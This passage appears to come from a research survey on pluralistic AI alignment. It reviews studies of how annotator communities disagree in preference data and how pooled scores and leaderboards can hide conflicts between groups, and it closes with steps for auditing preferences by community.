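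Tailored policies avoid Sen's paradox if communities care only about their own assistants. In the example, community 1 would then be equally happy with "neither" and "only 2's", and community 2 would like "only 2's" best. Local control leads to that outcome, and neither community would want to change it. With two communities, only one needs to be indifferent to the other's assistant, because it then gets its favourite outcome and so never joins a unanimous objection.

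*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that it is "no great loss" if each party runs its own AI system for its own goals, provided the system has little effect on outsiders. This is plausible for an assistant that explains contraception to people who ask, but much less so for one that writes propaganda about a neighboring community.

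## How much do real communities of annotators disagree?

Most of the communities in the earlier examples were invented, and their members agreed with one another more than real people do. Researchers who study real annotators find differences by gender, politics, age and language, but people within a group usually differ from one another more than the groups differ from each other.

### Ratings by gender, politics and ethnicity

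For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts. They used a model without safety filters so that some answers would be objectionable. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer.

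Raters gave the same answer different scores 85% of the time. This figure overstates the conflict, because even a one-point difference counts as disagreement. Three people picking scores at random would disagree 96% of the time.

To compare groups, the researchers fitted a regression that estimates how a rater's background changes the odds of a higher rating. They report, for example, that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Since the regression works in odds, this most likely means 18% lower odds of a higher rating, which is a smaller difference than it sounds. The last column shows how each effect would change a 50% chance of rating an answer above some point on the scale:

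| Group and comparison | Scale | Reported difference | 50% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
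| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

The study tabulates 20 combinations of four traits and five scales, and only seven show a significant effect.

These results show that the groups disagree about how toxic or helpful the answers are, but not necessarily about which answers are better. If men rate every answer slightly less toxic than women do, both groups can still rank the answers the same way and make the same choices in preference comparisons.

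People also disagreed within each group, so dividing the raters into these groups leaves much of the disagreement in place. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For toxicity, it was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. In the political and ethnic groups, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

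Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and had GPT-4o mini score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and on Black participants' ratings was similar in size. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

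So a group's ratings do measurably affect the model trained on them. But GPT-4o mini alone scored all the models, and its scores may not reflect each group's standards. Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so they might also rate the model trained on their own feedback more highly than GPT-4o mini does. Only ratings from each group's members could show whether the model trained on that group's feedback serves them better.

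Another experiment compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging did almost as well, even though it gives each answer a single label and hides who disagreed. Suppose two raters give an answer 1 for toxicity and a third gives it 5. The majority rating is 1, but the average rounds to 2, which keeps some of the third rater's concern. The experiment therefore supports keeping the strength of people's judgments, but gives little reason to keep minority views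 separate. The weak result for unanimous ratings may come from a lack of data, since raters fully agreed on only about 15% of answers.

The study also measured success by lower toxicity for everyone, which may not be what each group wants. It shows that groups disagree, but it doesn't test whether pooling hides errors or reverses a shared preference.

### Similar preferences across five countries

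*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, run for Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers in a local language.

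For most prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. The first contrasts traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, with secular and rational ones. The second contrasts "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, with self-expression. Of the four answers to each of these prompts, two leaned towards opposite ends of the dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers scored a choice 0 for the traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 1 for the secular or self-expression one. They averaged each person's scores, leaving out choices of the default answer.

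In every country, people's averages clustered around the balanced point but spread widely in all directions. The distributions were similar across countries, even though the two dimensions were derived to explain differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompts were everyday and non-political. If so, a separate model for each country would do little to resolve these particular disagreements, because every country has people on both sides.

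Some of the spread is probably chance. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if they were equally common. If people picked at random among the three scored answers, their averages would center near 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Random choices would also produce the same distribution in every country. One could separate stable values from chance by checking whether a person's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

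### Answers that annotators never see

Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers on the same two dimensions. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's average scores fell within the models' range, and the other 59% were more traditional, or more oriented towards survival, than any model's. Chance variation in people's scores affects the exact percentage but doesn't explain why nearly all the models lean the same way.

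Annotators can choose only among the answers they see, so their choices can understate how much communities disagree. Suppose someone writes that they are struggling with a loss. One community might prefer an answer that draws on faith, and another a secular answer. If the model offers four secular answers, the data won't show this conflict. When the researchers drew four answers independently from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and only 30% a survival-oriented one.

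The paper's remedy is to have the model write all four answers together and instruct it to represent diverse values. The paper calls this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither.

To test the effect on training, they tuned models towards each of the four values, using prompts from an earlier dataset. Models tuned on independently drawn answers beat the originals only about half the time, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models tuned on the diversified answers won around 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results here, so the experiment shows that the diversified data can teach a model these values, but not that people would like the tuned models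 better.

The survey shows disagreement within countries and a gap between people and models, but not a reversal. The distributions are similar across countries, so they give no sign that pooling the countries hides a conflict between them.

### Earlier datasets and what followed

Meta used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset with annotators from the same five countries. It follows PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated models' answers to their own prompts. According to Zhang and colleagues, the two datasets compare with Anthropic's HH data as follows:

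| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Unlike HH, PRISM recorded who made each judgment. But its participants mostly judged different conversations, so two communities' ratings may differ partly because they asked about different things. Community Alignment avoids this problem for part of its data by using shared prompts. Its annotators also explained 44% of their choices in their own words, which can help distinguish a conflict of values from, say, a dislike of long answers.

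DICES, a 2023 dataset by Lora Aroyo and colleagues, has ratings from several people for each conversation, but only for safety. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used it to train a separate interpretable model for each gender, age, education and ethnic group, based on the group's majority labels. Rules that appeared in only one group's model applied mainly to conversations that the groups labeled differently, which suggests that the groups disagree systematically. Training on majority labels leaves out disagreement within each group, however.

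*Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares annotators who judged the same pair of answers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so it shows disagreement between people but not necessarily between communities.

Later studies compare how communities rank whole models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom talked to two anonymous models at once and chose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but Americans aged 18 to 34 ranked Mistral's Magistral Medium first, while Britons aged 55 and over ranked it tenth. The overall ranking mildly masks this disagreement, since it doesn't show that younger Americans preferred a different model.

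*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reuses votes from the same project, restricted to 15 models. The largest ethnic group cast 62% of these votes and the smallest 6%, so a ranking based on the raw votes would mostly reflect the largest group. Petrova and colleagues avoid this by reweighting their results to match census data.

Larger differences appear between languages. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes in 116 languages from Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. When they ranked models separately by language family, the overall top five moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4's top-five overall rank masks its last place among 52 models in votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

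The size of the effect is less certain. Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two appearances per model, and so few votes can produce extreme scores by chance. They also tested the rankings' predictions on the same votes used to fit them. Random groups of votes produced much less extreme rankings than language groups did, so language does seem to matter. About 72% of decisive votes cancelled out against an opposite vote on the same two models, but this would also happen if the votes on every pair of models split 64 to 36, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether communities disagree or individuals find the choice difficult.

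### What people say they want

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. One researcher coded every response for the values it mentioned. Nearly half of participants (49%) asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25%. Participants didn't necessarily reject the values they left out, however, since the survey asked for only two to five sentences.

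Even people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources, others wanted all sides of an issue, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought were being censored. An answer that cites the scientific consensus might satisfy the first group and annoy the third.

People disagreed on some points. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it, while the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. Some requests depended on the situation, such as a wish that the AI never sound human unless asked to. A single choice between two answers cannot express such conditions.

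Differences between groups were again moderate. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than women to ask for warmth and friendliness, and people with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these comparisons exploratory. A second researcher coded a tenth of the responses and agreed only moderately with the first.

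The study compared stated wishes with actual choices in 50 PRISM conversations. Twelve contained answers with factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most errors. People may say they want accurate answers and then reward inaccurate ones, perhaps because they don't notice the mistakes, but two cases are too few to tell how often this happens. The study shows that people disagree in what they ask for, but it doesn't test for masking or reversal.

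### Differences between and within communities

In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts, which makes the raters easier to compare. Most prompts were borderline cases, and the scale ran from 0 (harmless) to 100 (maximally harmful). Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, such as political views combined with experience of online abuse.

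A share of 2.3% is small. If a single division into two equal groups accounted for all of it, and ratings within each group followed a bell curve, a random rating from the more lenient group would still be higher than one from the stricter group about 41% of the time. Li and colleagues note that traits could never explain a large share, because most of the variation comes from differences between prompts. They still consider the effect systematic because including traits improved their predictions.

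*Beyond Demographics* (2025) similarly found that language models could not reliably predict a person's ratings of texts from demographics alone. They did better when they could learn from examples of that person's own ratings, which for many tasks are more useful than knowing the person's age or ethnicity.

Communities can still conflict sharply over a few topics when their average difference is small, especially if they differ in opposite directions on different prompts. The share of variation between communities also depends on how researchers define them. Zhang and colleagues found people with traditional preferences and people with secular preferences in every country, so grouping people by their answers would reveal differences that grouping them by nationality misses. Researchers need to test such groups on new choices, because sorting people by their answers produces some difference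 between groups even when the answers are random.

### How much is inconsistency?

People also disagree with themselves. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri and colleagues, collects such cases and finds that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

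The statistic comes from the *PluriHarms* ratings, but the paper's appendix suggests a smaller number. The researchers split the raters at the median into a more consistent and a less consistent half. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the prompt's harm was above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) changed when they used only the more consistent half, and 11 (7.3%) changed when they used only the less consistent half. These percentages add up to 18.6%, so the published figure seems to combine two separate comparisons. Removing the less consistent raters changed about 11% of labels, and the appendix doesn't report how many would change if a random half were removed.

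The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But *PluriHarms* deliberately includes both mild and serious prompts. Someone who judges each prompt by its severity rather than its theme would look inconsistent, even if they would give each prompt the same rating a second time.

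More direct evidence comes from three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But raters on average scored the two reactor prompts 15 points apart, so some may have seen a real difference between them. For PRISM, the paper puts the rate of inconsistency on near-identical items at 20% in the main text but 55% in an appendix, so the true rate is unclear.

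Gender, age, education, ethnicity and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't remove it by excluding a particular community. Inconsistency can exaggerate disagreement within communities. If it is random, it also makes communities look more alike, which can hide a conflict between them. Suppose 90% of one community and 20% of another prefer A, but people answer at random a fifth of the time. The recorded shares would be 82% and 26%, and the gap would shrink from 70 points to 56.

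### Has anyone documented a reversal?

None of these studies documents a reversal of a shared preference, and a search of preprints found no example in preference data for language models. The closest cases come from other kinds of data.

The clearest reversal is from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. Alipourfard and colleagues looked at users who wrote several answers in one session. Later answers were more likely to be accepted in the pooled data, but less likely among sessions of the same length. Pooling reversed the trend because only long sessions contain a fifth or sixth answer, and answers from long sessions were accepted more often overall. This is a true reversal in human feedback on text, but the groups are sessions rather than communities, and nobody compared two answers to the same prompt.

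*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes a near-reversal. One recommendation model did significantly better than another on a whole dataset, but significantly worse on a part containing 99% of the data. The reversal was incomplete because the first model did better on the remaining 1%. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) also invokes Simpson's paradox, for language models trained to be less biased. Its combined results showed no harmful side effects, but separate results for ambiguous questions showed more bias about appearance, sexual orientation and disability. This is closer to masking, and it involves types of question rather than communities' preferences.

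The lack of examples is weak evidence that reversals don't happen, because few datasets could reveal one. HH and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, and Arena does not record who voted. The shared prompts in Community Alignment let researchers compare communities on the same answers but, as shown earlier, a direct comparison of two answers cannot reverse by itself. A reversal would have to appear in scores fitted across many comparisons, with different communities judging different pairs of answers.

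The data from Petrova and colleagues may come closest to these conditions. They ran a separate tournament for each demographic group, and an algorithm chose pairs of models whose result was still uncertain in that group, so a pair could be judged more often in one group than in another. Their statistical model estimates each group's deviations from the overall scores, which should reduce the danger, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the merged votes would not.

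The modest group differences suggest that reversals, if they occur, mostly affect close calls. In the earlier three-answer example, a reversal was possible only if the communities' utilities for C differed by more than their shared margin between A and B. The largest ethnic difference that Ali and colleagues report, 58% higher odds, corresponds to about 0.46 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If communities differed by that much about C, only a shared preference weaker than about 61 to 39 could reverse. This estimate is rough because ratings are not comparisons and an average over many answers is a poor guide to the most divisive ones. Two communities could differ by far more on a question about religion.

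## How can one detect a conflict that pooled scores hide?

A model can match a population's pooled opinion exactly and still be wrong about every community in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, discussed earlier, 80% of one group and 20% of another equally large group choose A, and the model swaps the two groups' opinions.

The pooled error is a weighted average of the groups' errors, and here these have opposite signs:

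½ × (20% − 80%) + ½ × (80% − 20%) = 0

A large pooled error therefore means that the model is wrong about at least one community, but a developer can't tell from a small one how accurate the model is for any community. The developer can keep the errors from cancelling by averaging their absolute values, which gives 60 percentage points in this example.

A model can mask a conflict without swapping the groups' opinions. An ordinary reward model has no information about who is asking, so it makes the same prediction for both groups. The prediction that best fits the pooled data is 50%, which is 30 points too low for one group and 30 points too high for the other, so the pooled error is again zero.

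To calculate errors by community, a developer has to know which community each choice came from. Most preference datasets don't record this, and developers can't infer it from the choices alone.

### Why more anonymous comparisons don't help

Consider two constructed populations. In the first, 70% of people share one set of preferences and 30% have exactly the opposite ones. In the second, 40% have the same preferences as the first population's majority, and the other 60% pick at random. If a member of that majority chooses one answer over another with probability s, the share of each population that chooses it is

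first population: 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

second population: 0.4s + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.4s

The shares are equal for every pair of answers, so even unlimited anonymous comparisons would not be enough to distinguish the populations. Yet a policy trained on these comparisons conflicts with the preferences of 30% of the people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that when communities have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons cannot reveal both how large the communities are and what each one prefers, regardless of sample size. The paper supports this with a simulation of two communities that have opposing preferences over five attributes of an answer. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled choices gave almost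 no weight to any attribute. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the whole population but 0.06 to 0.07 within the communities, which corresponds to typical errors of about 9 and 25 percentage points. As the simulated communities became more different, the ratio of within-community error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32.

The paper proposes that work on pluralistic alignment should disclose four things:

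- which communities the data contain, and in what proportions
- what the model predicts for each community, and how uncertain those predictions are
- how much the data leave undetermined
- how the results change if one assumes a different mix of communities

The last item matters most when the data have no labels. In the example above, a developer could assume either that 30% of people disagree with the majority or that 60% are indifferent, and both assumptions would fit the data perfectly.

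A different kind of question can reveal the mix. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that one choice between two answers from each of infinitely many users is not enough, but that one choice among three answers can be. Suppose that half of the users value A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. Every pair then splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody cared. If users instead pick the best of all three, the two cases look different:

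| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two opposed communities | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The general result relies on a 2012 theorem from econometrics. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, that the answers vary enough in those features, and that people's preferences don't affect which answers they see. The last condition fails when users write their own prompts, as described earlier.

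The practical gain from offering three options instead of two was modest in a simulation with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice, and an algorithm sorted the users into types and trained a model for each. With three options per choice, the best model for each of the opposed types predicted 58% of that type's preferences, compared with 52% and 55% with two options. Models trained using the users' true types reached 76% and 77%.

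Developers who have only anonymous comparisons can still look for signs of conflict using distributional preference learning, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the method can detect when hidden context strongly affects comparisons by measuring how much of the variation in scores the answers explain. This could help a developer decide where to collect better data, but it can't show which communities disagree.

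### Asking the same person twice

Asking the same people the same question twice can show whether a 60/40 split comes from inconsistent individuals or from lasting disagreement between people. Either way, two randomly chosen people disagree in 48% of cases. If everyone picks A 60% of the time, one person asked twice also gives different answers in 48% of cases. If 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, each person gives the same answer both times.

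Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the difference between these two rates measures lasting disagreement exactly:

(rate between different people) − (rate for the same person) = τ / 2

Here τ is four times the variance across people in the chance of choosing A. It is 0 in the first case and 0.96 in the second.

Forcing annotators to choose can also hide a third kind of response, since some might think that the answers are equally good or that neither is acceptable. If they pick at random, their choices look like noise or disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues prove that letting annotators abstain reveals how common such responses are, and that abstention and repeated questions together recover everything in their model of disagreement. They suggest that developers ask further questions when abstentions are common, personalise when lasting disagreement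 is high, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise.

Measuring τ for a single pair of answers takes many judgments. When the pair's τ and abstention rate each lie 0.2 from their thresholds, the guarantee calls for about 3,800 people who judge the pair twice and 15,300 who judge it once to be 95% sure of classifying it correctly. Estimating an average over many pairs takes far fewer. With 1,000 repeated judgments and 1,000 judgments by two different people, a developer can estimate the average difference with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

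Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, and their proof assumes that a person's two judgments are independent given their preferences. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement. Mixing in other tasks and waiting a few days between the two judgments should reduce this.

Lasting disagreement between people can exist within communities as well as between them, and a similar subtraction can separate the two. If 90% of one community and 20% of an equally large one prefer A to B, two people drawn at random from the whole population disagree 49.5% of the time. Two people from the same community disagree 25% of the time on average. The 24.5-point difference comes from community membership, and it would be zero if both communities preferred A equally often.

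### Averages over comparisons and over groups

Once the data are labeled by group, the choice of average affects what a developer notices. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 75% of choices in a group that supplies 900 comparisons, 60% in a group that supplies 80, and 45% in a group that supplies 20. A micro average, which weights every comparison equally, is 73%. A macro average, which weights every group equally, is 60%. The macro average better reflects the model's lower accuracy in the smaller groups, but a developer can't tell from either average that the model predicts one group's choices less accurately than a coin flip would.

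In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) compared these averages on PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. They trained a small Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO) and measured its preference margin, the difference between the log probabilities it gives to the chosen and the rejected answer. Margins varied widely across annotators' education levels, and groups with fewer comparisons tended to fall below both averages.

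These results are evidence of masking in real preference data, but those for the smallest groups are uncertain. Imai and colleagues used 425 test examples per dataset, so some education groups probably contributed only a handful. PRISM participants also wrote many of their own prompts, so a group's low margin could be due to harder prompts rather than a model that serves the group badly.

MixDPO lets the strength of a preference vary between comparisons, whereas standard DPO assumes it is constant. It learns a distribution of strengths during training and needs no group labels. On PRISM, it raised both the micro and the macro average for the Pythia-2.8B model. The version with a gamma distribution increased that model's win rate against a baseline from 51% to 62%, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. But on Anthropic's HH data, the same version lowered the win rate from 69% to 58%, while a version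 with a lognormal distribution raised it to 72%.

Imai and colleagues also suggest using the spread of the learned preference strengths to measure how diverse a dataset's preferences are. As they expected, the spread was generally larger for PRISM and Community Alignment than for HH. However, a small spread doesn't prove that communities agree, because MixDPO assumes that everyone ranks two answers in the same order and differs only in how strongly they prefer one to the other. If two communities of equal size want opposite answers, the model can fit their 50/50 split by scoring the answers equally, whatever the distribution of strengths.

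### Leaderboards that leave out a large minority

Even a leaderboard with unlimited votes from perfectly consistent users can hide a conflict. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. Sixty percent of users rank them from a (best) to f (worst), and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Each model gets 60% of the votes against every model later in the alphabet, so a Bradley-Terry fit produces the majority's ranking. Its top three models are the minority's three least favourite.

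They then construct another population with exactly the same 60/40 result for every pair, but in which each user's favourite is a, b or c, so the same top three now suits everyone. Since the pairwise totals are identical in the two cases, no method that uses only those totals can tell whether the leaderboard excludes a large minority.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose local stability as a test. A set of k models is locally stable if at most 1/k of users prefer any one model outside the set to every model in it. A ranking passes if its top k models are locally stable for every k. In the first population, the top three fail because 40% of users prefer f to all of them, which exceeds the limit of 33%. The top two pass because their limit is 50%, but the top four and the top five fail by wider margins than the top three.

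Local stability doesn't require anyone to define the communities in advance, because it covers every sufficiently large set of users who would all prefer the same excluded model. However, it needs several comparisons from each user and doesn't cover small communities. For a top ten, a group of 5% of users is too small to violate it.

To test Bradley-Terry rankings on realistic preferences, Haghtalab and colleagues built a simulation from votes on the leaderboard LMArena (now called Arena). They ranked the top 20 models separately for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then generated users whose rankings varied around these. With the least variation, the Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation, it violated local stability only for the top five, and with the most variation it had no violations. Their two proposed methods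 satisfied local stability in every case.

The simulated communities are people interested in different kinds of prompt, so the results don't show that the real leaderboard excludes any demographic or cultural group. The proposed methods choose each user's next comparison based on earlier ones, so they can't run on votes that a leaderboard has already collected. The theoretical guarantee for choosing a set of k models is weak because it allows about 16 times the limit, which rules out nothing for a top ten, although the methods did much better in the experiments.

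### Can a language model stand in for a community?

A developer without annotators from every community might ask a language model to predict what each one prefers. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested how well this works with 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. They gave 17 models a profile of a community, based on its popular posts and comments, and set four tasks:

| Task | Best result |
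| --- | --- |
| Pick the answer the community prefers | 40% correct |
| Predict how opinion divides among the answers | Most popular answer correct 35% of the time |
| Identify the community from its opinions | 84% correct |
| Write a reply typical of the community | DeepSeek-R1 rated highest |

The questions had four possible answers on average, so random guessing would get about 25% on the first task. The models were far better at recognising communities than at predicting their preferences, perhaps because a question's topic often reveals the community. They were also less accurate for small communities than for popular ones. An average over all questions would hide this difference, and developers are least likely to have annotators for the small communities.

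Some of the scores may understate what models can do. DeepSeek-R1 chose the most popular answer only 10% of the time, well below chance. Lin and Wei attribute its poor results on such tasks to its style of reasoning, but they limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut the reasoning short. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones might do better.

The correct answers are uncertain as well. Reddit publishes a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes but not the two totals, so Lin and Wei had to estimate how opinion was divided. Users can also upvote a comment because it is funny or they saw it first. On this evidence, a model's predictions could help decide which communities to ask, but they are a poor replacement for asking.

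### Which groups to compare

Whether a test detects a hidden conflict depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If religious and secular users disagree strongly but every age group contains the same mix of the two, a comparison by age won't show the disagreement.

National figures often hide disagreement between communities within a country. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the privileges the country grants to Malays and other indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% supported equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. The pooled national preference is therefore a poor target for a model on this question.

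Chua and colleagues' own study asked 20 Malaysians which answers they found acceptable to prompts based on local online discussions. Each prompt had three answers and three judges. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more judges. Choosing a single winner for those prompts would discard an answer that most judges had accepted. For example, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

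However, the 79% is weak evidence about conflicts between communities. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted each at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. The study suggests that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice would hide. But it has too few participants to compare Malaysian communities or estimate national opinion.

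Dividing people into smaller groups reveals more differences but makes the estimates noisier. If two groups of 100 people each split evenly on a question, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is about 14 percentage points. With 25 people in each group, it is 28 points. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. In 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

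Pooling votes across different kinds of prompts can also hide differences. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 LMArena votes by topic and found that model rankings changed from one topic to another. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming, so software developers' needs have a large influence on the overall ranking. Jung and colleagues chose 400 clusters as a compromise, because having more clusters made the topics more specific but left each with fewer votes and wider confidence intervals.

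There are three main ways to define the groups:

| Groups | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic, such as age or religion | Outsiders can check who is in them and compare them with a census | Members often disagree with one another |
| Self-chosen, such as online forums | Members may share norms and interests | Active members may not represent the rest, and many people belong to several |
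| Inferred from people's answers | Can find divisions that nobody thought to ask about | Needs many answers per person, and can find patterns in noise |

An audit can sensibly start with demographic groups, because a developer may have a duty not to serve people of a particular age or religion badly, even if membership in the group predicts little about any one person. Wu and Bodhwani also consider demographic labels most defensible for defining and auditing a population, but warn against assuming that a group has one standard view. The annotator studies described earlier suggest that grouping people by their answers can capture more of the disagreement than grouping them by demographics.

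Finding groups doesn't guarantee that modeling them separately will help. Chidambaram and colleagues used real opinion polls to simulate users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per user. Models for groups inferred from the answers correctly predicted 71% to 77% of preferences, depending on the country, about as well as models trained with the true country labels. But a single model trained on everybody predicted 68% to 75%, and it did slightly better than the inferred-group models in Indonesia and Mexico. A difference between groups therefore matters to a developer only if it changes which answers the model should give.

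### When splitting the data misleads

Splitting can also create a misleading result. Suppose a company randomly assigns 100 users to each of two assistants and asks whether they were satisfied. These numbers are constructed:

| | Satisfied with A | Satisfied with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short conversations | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Long conversations | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
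| All conversations | 82 of 100 (82%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

B does better in both short and long conversations, but A is the better assistant. A solves most problems quickly, which is why it has more short conversations. Dividing the data by length removes this benefit from the comparison, so the pooled result is the right one.

An analyst cannot tell from the numbers alone whether to split the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes confounders, such as expertise in the earlier medical example, from mediators, through which a treatment works. To estimate a treatment's total effect, an analyst should split the data by a confounder but not by a mediator. The encyclopedia's example of a mediator is pregnancy in a study of birth control and blood clots. The pill can cause clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can cause them too. Comparing only women with the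 same pregnancy status would leave out that benefit.

In preference data, a person's community is normally a confounder if it affects which answers they judge, since an answer doesn't change the reader's religion or first language. Conversation length and whether the user came back the next day are often effects of the answer, as are groups inferred from the choices under study. A developer who wants to group people by their responses should therefore use responses to a separate set of questions.

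Randomly assigning prompts and answers removes the confounding, but splitting the scores by community is still useful. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, communities can respond differently to the same answer even when everyone is equally likely to see it, and the average then hides which communities the answer suits.

### An audit that a developer could run

1. Choose the communities before looking at the results, and record why each one matters. Include some combinations, such as older women, only where there will be enough respondents.
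2. Select a few hundred pairs of answers, including some on contested topics. Have a random sample of every community judge the same pairs, and let people abstain or reject both answers.
3. Ask some people to judge the same pair again a few days later. Compare how often people contradict themselves, disagree with members of their own community, and disagree with people in general.
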